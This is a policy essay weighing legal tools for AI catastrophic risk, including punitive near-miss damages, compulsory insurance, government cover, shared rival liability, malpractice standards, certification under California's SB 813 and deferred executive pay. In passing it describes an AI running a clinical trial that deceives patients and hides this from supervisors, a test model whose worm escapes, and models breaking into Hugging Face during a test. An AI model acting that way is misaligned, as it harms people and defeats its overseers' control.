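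The older fields never solved this problem. Neither the bankers of 2008 nor the contractor in Malatya seems to have seen the danger, although they all had a lot to lose.

Executives who do take extinction seriously already stand to lose their own lives and families, so a fine that nobody would survive to collect would not deter them further. If they continue anyway, they may believe that they are more careful than their rivals, or that someone else will build the technology if they don't.

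Liability is more likely to influence executives when the possible disaster is smaller. According to an Axios report cited by Kahn, leading AI executives and researchers "believe a major incident is inevitable", most likely a cyberattack. If they expect their company to survive the attack, they have good reason to care about who pays for it. For larger risks, the best approach is to impose a cost that doesn't depend on what the executive believes. A company has to pay an insurance premium or meet a safety rule now, even if its chief executive thinks the danger is imaginary. The insurer or regulator must then judge the risk better than the executive does.

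### The cost to useful technology

Ball argues that many of America's most innovative industries developed with some protection from lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone masts and social media. Software has had broader protection in practice, because it rarely causes physical injury and its makers disclaim responsibility in their terms of use. Ball credits software with driving much of America's growth over two decades and fears that tort liability could bring this to a "dramatic halt".

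Kahn adds that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that has to pay whenever a hospital misuses its model may prefer to offer medical advice itself, where it can control how people use the model. Large AI companies could then grow larger under a rule meant to restrain them.

The economic argument behind these warnings is that developers collect only part of the value they create. A hypothetical example compares two products that each cause $50 million of harm even though the developer takes reasonable care.

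| | Medical adviser | Hacking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit to everyone | $100m | $30m |
| Part the developer earns | $20m | $20m |
| Harm to others | $50m | $50m |
| Society's net gain | $50m | –$20m |
| Developer's gain under negligence | $20m | $20m |
| Developer's gain under strict liability | –$30m | –$30m |

Strict liability removes both products from the market, including the one that society should want. Negligence leaves both on the market, including the hacking tool, which does more harm than good, unless a court decides that releasing it was itself careless. Critics of strict liability tend to emphasise the loss of the useful product, while supporters tend to emphasise the harm from the hacking tool.

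Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits that developers aren't paid for. With subsidies of $80 million for the medical adviser and $10 million for the hacking tool, the developer would sell only the medical adviser. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could set subsidies so precisely. A general subsidy for AI would not help, because a developer that feared lawsuits would still make its model refuse to answer useful questions, such as how much of a common medicine is safe to take.

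Ball's examples also support immunity less than they first appear to. Vaccine makers received protection but need a regulator's approval, and American rocket companies received it but need a licence and insurance against harm to the public. Social media is closer to plain immunity, and many people regard its record as a warning. The historical evidence is also mixed. Lawsuits drove companies out of the whooping cough vaccine business, but heavier liability for New England's bankers does not seem to have held back the spread of steam power.

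The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ball doubts that AI should keep software's protection for much longer and accepts that the contracts he favours would not deal with catastrophes. According to *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Weil wants society to have the benefits of AI doctors and self-driving cars, and focuses on harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Stricter liability for that kind of harm, limited to the most dangerous capabilities, would hold back innovation less than strict liability for everything. Ramakrishnan's remaining objection is that dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who repair it.

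| Obstacle | Closest older case | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm exceeds the company's assets | Nuclear accidents, bank failures | Worse in AI | Possible losses are larger, and no scheme pools them |
| Extinction leaves nobody to sue | None | New | No payment is possible afterwards |
| No settled standard of care | Medicine and construction largely solved it | Worse in AI | Developers have little agreed practice |
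| Harm passes through several parties | Construction, nuclear suppliers | Worse in AI | Nobody can trace many uses of open models |
| Few accidents to learn from | Nuclear power | Worse in AI | Models change before claims settle |
| Liability discourages testing and reporting | Medicine, cladding | Worse in AI | Outsiders depend on developers' own knowledge |
| Foreign companies escape the rules | Shipping, banking | Shared | Owners and business can move |
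| One company's speed makes rivals less careful | Banks competing for profits | Worse in AI | A race could put people everywhere at risk |
| Executives do not believe in the danger | Banking, construction | Shared | Expected penalties seem tiny |
| Liability deters useful products | Vaccines | Shared | Companies earn only part of the benefit |

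## Proposals that adapt liability, insurance and pay to AI developers

Legal scholars and policy writers have proposed ways around several of these obstacles, mostly by adapting a rule from an older field.

| Proposal | Older model | Main obstacle it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages after near misses | Extra damages for injurers who often escape liability | Harm exceeds the company's assets |
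| Compulsory insurance that rises with capability | Nuclear operators, French builders | Executives do not believe in the danger |
| Government cover with a fee based on risk | Early government cover for nuclear accidents | No private insurer could pay |
| Rivals pay what one developer cannot | Funds that pay the customers of failed insurers | Harm exceeds assets; companies race |
| A professional standard of care | Medical malpractice | No settled standard of care |
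| Protection from lawsuits for certified developers | Building inspection | No settled standard; cost to useful technology |
| Deferred shares for executives | Bankers' bonuses | Decision-makers keep gains from risks that others bear |

### Punitive damages after a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for near misses. He was still presenting this plan in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

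Weil's example of a near miss is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures some into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes them ill, and they sue. Suppose 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would have the court award each person an extra $20 million.

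His general formula, from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to one victim.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for.
- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the expected total for all victims.
- EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk follows this kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
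- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

Suppose a model harms two groups of victims who are owed the same compensation. It deceived one group, for an EP of 1, and made arithmetic mistakes that hurt the other, for an EP of 0.2. The average EP is 0.6, so the deceived group receives five-sixths of the punitive damages.

The judgment-proof firm from the earlier example shows how large an award would have to be. It has $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. It could not pay $90 billion of that, so $900 million of expected harm goes unpaid. Suppose the firm also has a 10 percent chance of a near miss that does $50 million of damage. For its expected payments to cover the $900 million, it would have to pay $9 billion for each near miss, on top of the $50 million.

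The formula gives that answer only if CT is the compensation expected in advance, which is 10 percent of $50 million, or $5 million. Weil defines CT this way, but he also suggests that courts could measure the harm the system did. If a court used the actual $50 million, the award would be only $900 million. The firm would pay it one time in ten, so it would expect to pay $90 million, a tenth of what is needed. The award in the clinical trial example is too small for the same reason, unless the near miss was certain to happen.

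If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, the award must be $99 billion, which the firm cannot pay. Weil acknowledges this limit. Punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest sum anyone could pay if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for medicines.

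### When near-miss damages make a firm more careful

Even an award of the right size may not improve safety, because the firm takes a precaution only if it lowers the firm's own expected payments. Without any precaution, this firm expects to pay $900 million in punitive damages and $100 million for the catastrophe itself, or $1 billion in total. The table shows how much different precautions would save the firm, excluding the small sums it owes near-miss victims in compensation.

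| Precaution halves the chance of | Award after a near miss | New expected payments | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only | Stays at $9bn | $950m | $50m |
| Catastrophe only | Falls to $4.5bn with the risk | $500m | $500m |
| Both | $9bn | $500m | $500m |
| Near misses only | Stays at $9bn | $550m | $450m |
| Near misses only | Rises to $18bn, but the firm can pay only $10bn | $600m | $400m |

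If a precaution against catastrophe costs $200 million, the firm declines it in the first row and takes it in the second and third. The award therefore works if courts adjust it to the risk the firm actually ran, or if the same precautions prevent both near misses and catastrophes.

In the last two rows, the firm saves at least $400 million without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it might train its model not to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. Under Weil's formula, rarer near misses should lead to larger awards, which would remove the benefit of suppressing them. But this stops working once the awards exceed what the firm can pay. If the firm cut near misses to 1 percent, its expected payments would fall to $200 million.

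Weil says in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that he worries companies would "iron out" the cases they can be sued for and leave the catastrophic risk in place. The EP term directs more of the money to victims whose injuries are closely tied to that risk. But it only divides up the total, so it would not help much if no injuries were closely tied to the risk.

Courts would also have to estimate the risk. Weil suggests that technical experts test whether a model is capable of causing each kind of catastrophe and, if so, how likely it would be to cause it. The estimate would have to reflect the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release, because a failure changes the estimate. A failure suggests the model was more dangerous than people thought, but also makes a later catastrophe less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw the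 model. Weil argues that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction.

American law is a more immediate barrier. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. In the clinical trial example, punitive damages would be 200 times ordinary compensation. Weil told Filan that courts are unlikely to make such a change themselves. State legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, and a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies advance notice.

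### Insurance that rises with capability

Under Weil's insurance rule, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could not release the system without cover for that amount. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer could ask investors to put up the money instead. An executive who thinks disaster is impossible would still have to convince someone more cautious. Like French builders and nuclear operators, the developer would have to arrange the money before anything went wrong.

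The rule depends on liability, because a company that nobody can successfully sue has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability.

The main weakness of requiring insurance is that nobody sells enough cover. Weil puts the largest policies at about $10 billion, while his original paper treated losses of up to $1 trillion as insurable. If the regulator required $100 billion of cover for a model, the rule could in effect ban it. Weil accepts that some developers would have to wait. The regulator would then largely decide which models reach the public, because its estimate of the worst harm would determine how much cover each model needs.

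Insurers might also fail to make developers safer. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout responds to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will charge safer AI companies less. Trout thinks insurers could reduce harm, but that intervention is needed for them to do so. As the economic theory predicts, much depends on whether insurers can tell which precautions a developer takes.

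AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from financial markets through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which the fund uses to pay for the damage. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less interest.

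The article estimates that investors would want a return of 10 to 14 percent a year. At that rate, five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. That is no more than the private insurance for one American nuclear site, although the article predicts that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The reward for safety would also be small at first. If a better safety score cut a developer's rate from 14 to 10 percent on $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year, far too little to justify a $200 million precaution. For investors, an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares at the same time as they lost their money on the bonds.

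### Government cover priced by experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure catastrophic losses from AI. Every developer that used more than a set amount of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run.

The government once sold similar cover to nuclear operators, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power, so careful and careless operators of equally large plants paid the same. Trout wants the fee to reflect risk. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey.

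To encourage honest answers, he would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The government pays a bonus for answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40 percent of experts say a disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but the group predicted only 25 percent would, those who gave that answer earn the bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it expect, so each expert can expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicted.

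A developer still has a reason to understate the danger, because a low estimate reduces its fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Developers would then have no reason to understate their rivals' risks unless they colluded, though they might exaggerate them. He would also make sure most of the experts were independent.

Charging in advance has two advantages over punitive damages. First, developers pay even if no near miss happens, and whether or not their executives believe in the danger. Second, the sums are more affordable. The firm in the example, with $10 billion in assets, would pay $900 million to cover the $100 billion catastrophe and $9.9 billion to cover the $1 trillion one. It could only just afford the second fee, but the matching punitive award would be $99 billion.

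Trout makes four criticisms of Weil's plan:

- It would be a new use of punitive damages that might violate the Constitution.
- Smaller harms that reliably go with catastrophic risk may be hard to find.
- Courts' estimates would be inconsistent and ignore much of the available information.
- The threat would be so unclear that developers might do better to spend money on lawyers than on safety.

In other work, Weil replies to the third objection that any policy needs an estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This defence is reasonable, but it does not help if there are too few near misses for juries to consider.

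Trout's plan has a similar problem, because the survey rewards experts for being honest, but they could all be honestly mistaken. Nuclear insurers faced the same difficulty, even though the machines they insured were far better understood than AI. Trout also acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing and that participants could collude. He would fine those who colluded, reward people who reported it, and ban developers from surveying the same experts shortly before the official survey.

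Trout's fee could also repeat the fault he finds in the nuclear scheme. He recommends basing it on computing power, but two models that used the same amount can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Weil makes this point against a general tax on AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one AI developer may take much more care than another. The survey would therefore need separate questions about each developer.

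Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which companies tend to neglect. The government would add more money to projects that several developers support. The formula, called quadratic financing, adds up the square roots of the developers' contributions and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the government. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but a developer could cheat by splitting its contribution among several donors that only appear to be separate.

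### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that a developer that causes a catastrophe should pay what it can, and its rivals should pay the rest. American states have a similar arrangement for insurers. When an insurer fails, a fund financed by the others pays its customers' claims. Friedman hopes the plan would also slow the race between developers, since each would lose money if a rival were careless.

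If the firm in the example caused $100 billion of harm and had four equally large rivals, each rival would owe $22.5 billion. If the chance of that harm were 1 percent, each rival would expect to pay $225 million. In the earlier nuclear example, an owner expected to pay only about $150,000 a year for accidents at other plants, so AI developers would have a much stronger reason to watch each other. But rivals with $10 billion each could not pay $22.5 billion, and the harm could be far greater than $100 billion. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

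Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps insure each other, as many large American law firms do. He would add an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety without fear of prosecution.

The developer at fault would still lose no more than its own assets, so the plan would make that developer safer only if its rivals can put pressure on it. Nuclear operators could inspect each other partly because they ran similar plants in separate local markets, but AI developers compete directly and have much to hide from each other. An insurer and a regulator also backed the nuclear inspectors, and Friedman's plan would probably need the same support.

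The shares could also fail to match each developer's risk. Friedman would charge riskier developers more, as American deposit insurance does with banks. But the measures he suggests, such as computing power and revenue, mostly reflect size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, careless one.

Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company runs out of money, because bankruptcy might interrupt its safety research or let a less careful company buy its technology. Early payment would weaken the responsible company's reason to be careful, so he suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan. In either version, rivals pay only after a court has found someone liable, and the plan doesn't make liability easier to prove.

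### Judging AI developers like doctors

Malpractice law offers a way to judge care in a field where experts disagree. Choi (2024) points out in *AI Malpractice* that the customary standard for doctors protects anyone who followed an accepted practice, even one that most colleagues reject.

Choi thinks this approach suits work where the science is uncertain enough to require judgment, bad results are unavoidable even with good work, and society needs the service anyway. In his view, AI development largely met the first two conditions but not yet the third. He therefore preferred to start with strict liability, which American law once applied to aviation, and move to malpractice rules as society came to depend on AI. If experts agreed on basic standards, courts could use ordinary negligence instead.

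Later that year, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi was more favourable to judging developers by accepted practice straight away. Expert witnesses would have to explain that practice in court, which would make it public. Courts could also punish conduct that no competent developer would defend.

Malpractice claims have other advantages for victims. Professionals can't use a contract to avoid them, whereas software companies routinely disclaim responsibility in their terms of use. Courts also allow malpractice claims for purely financial losses, which could help victims of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. However, malpractice claims usually come from clients, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's client in that test.

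The obvious weakness is that the people the standard is meant to control would set it. Choi mentions the risk of a "conspiracy of silence", in which professionals protect careless colleagues. This could be worse in AI than in medicine, because there are only a few frontier developers, all competing with each other. If they all shortened their safety testing, the shorter tests could become accepted practice. Frakes and Jena's study of changes in medical standards suggests that a stricter standard can improve care, but courts or legislators had to impose it.

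Individual developers might also need their own malpractice insurance, which doesn't exist yet. The alternative is to hold their employers liable, but companies could then try to avoid responsibility by giving more work to independent contractors.

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes settling what counts as careful before anyone is hurt. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which would reduce the risk that lawsuits drive useful products off the market. The protection covers only customers' misuse, so a developer could still be sued if its own test went wrong.

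Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored a similar bill in California, SB 813. The bill changed a great deal along the way:

- In March 2025 it gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).
- By May it only created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could challenge with evidence, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).
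- A later version called for a state commission to choose the certifiers, now called independent verification organisations, according to a California Legislature analysis.
- The legislature passed the bill on 30 August 2026, as Fathom (2026) announced, and it became law on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The first two versions differ greatly. Immunity would end a family's case once the company showed its certificate, while a presumption would still let the family show that the company had been careless. Victims who sue for negligence must already prove carelessness, so the presumption might have changed less than it seems, though a certificate could still impress a jury.

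Immunity removes the reason to do more than the certificate requires, as Shavell's model showed for compliance with regulations. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that protection tied to a particular standard could freeze safety practices while people in the field are still learning what works.

The strictness of certification also depends on who chooses the certifier. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a forum post about Ball's plan, describes a marketplace in which developers would need to meet only one of the approved standards. A certifier that asked for more than its competitors could lose customers, as strict Turkish inspection firms did when contractors chose their own inspectors. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* reports that the original bill required certifiers to be financially independent and approved them for only three years at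 a time. This would let the state remove a lenient certifier, but only if officials noticed the leniency.

Interest in outside checks has spread beyond California. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In July Fathom welcomed a federal bill on independent verification, the FRONTIER Act. These checks don't have to come with protection from lawsuits. French builders, for example, remain liable after an inspection.

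### Deferred pay for AI executives

Few people have suggested applying bankers' pay rules to AI developers, and there seems to be no detailed proposal to defer or claw back AI executives' shares. This is surprising, since the problem is similar to the one in banking. An executive may sell shares after a successful release and leave before anyone discovers the harm it caused.

The banking evidence suggests that deferring executives' pay would not achieve much by itself. Suppose releasing a model early would add $100 million to the value of an executive's shares but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, after which the executive would forfeit $1 billion of deferred shares. The expected loss from forfeiture is only $10 million, so the executive would still expect to gain from the early release.

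The threat is much stronger if the company cancels the shares for breaking a safety rule, whether or not any harm follows. If the executive skipped required tests and had a 50 percent chance of being caught, the expected loss would be $500 million. The threat would work even if the executive didn't believe in the danger. But someone would have to define the required tests, and directors who wanted an early release might not enforce the penalty, so outside auditors or a regulator would have to check compliance.

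A company could also offset the rule by giving executives more shares, as banks offset the EU's bonus cap by raising salaries. Executives could escape the rule by selling the company or moving to a rival, unless the buyer or new employer had to keep the restrictions in place. Another option, also unproven, is to adapt Britain's regime for senior bankers and make a named executive personally accountable for testing.

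### How much should liability carry?

Weil wants tort law at the centre of AI policy, with other rules to fill the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation at the centre, and would choose it over tort law if they had to pick one. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a support for it afterwards.

They do value lawsuits, because courts can judge new kinds of conduct without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. But judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair, and some harms, such as election interference, give no individual grounds to sue. Liability also leaves the decision to release a model with the company. If ten companies estimate the danger of similar models, the one with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait,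 even if its estimate is the least accurate.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address that last problem. He argues against relying on regulation mainly because a regulator has to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. Strict liability instead rewards companies for finding out how to make their systems safe. He thinks rules work well for enforcing precautions that people already understand, but companies that expected to pay for harm would probably take most of those precautions anyway.

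The two sides partly agree. Weil concedes that his insurance requirement is partly a form of regulation, since a company could not release a model without it. He also accepts a role for direct rules on open models and on protecting models from foreign governments' hackers. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether near misses will be common enough, and awards small enough for companies to pay, for liability to reach the largest risks. The worked example suggests that it often won't. In that case, a fee, an insurance requirement or a safety rule has to bind the developer before release. Weil's case is much stronger for harm that companies can afford to pay for.

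Courts may have to act before legislators settle the question. Choi cites the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who describes judge-made law as a "first-draft regulatory framework" for AI. In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that, during a test, created a computer worm that escaped and damaged machines around the world. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The harm was different, but in either case a court could ask whether the company had contained its test properly.

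Sharkey's comparison with medicines also supports letting courts go first, because lawsuits can reveal dangers that regulators later address. But lawsuits often take years, and most viable claims settle before any judgment. Weil wants legislatures to announce strict liability and near-miss damages in advance instead of waiting for judges to develop the rules, because companies can respond only to liability they expect.
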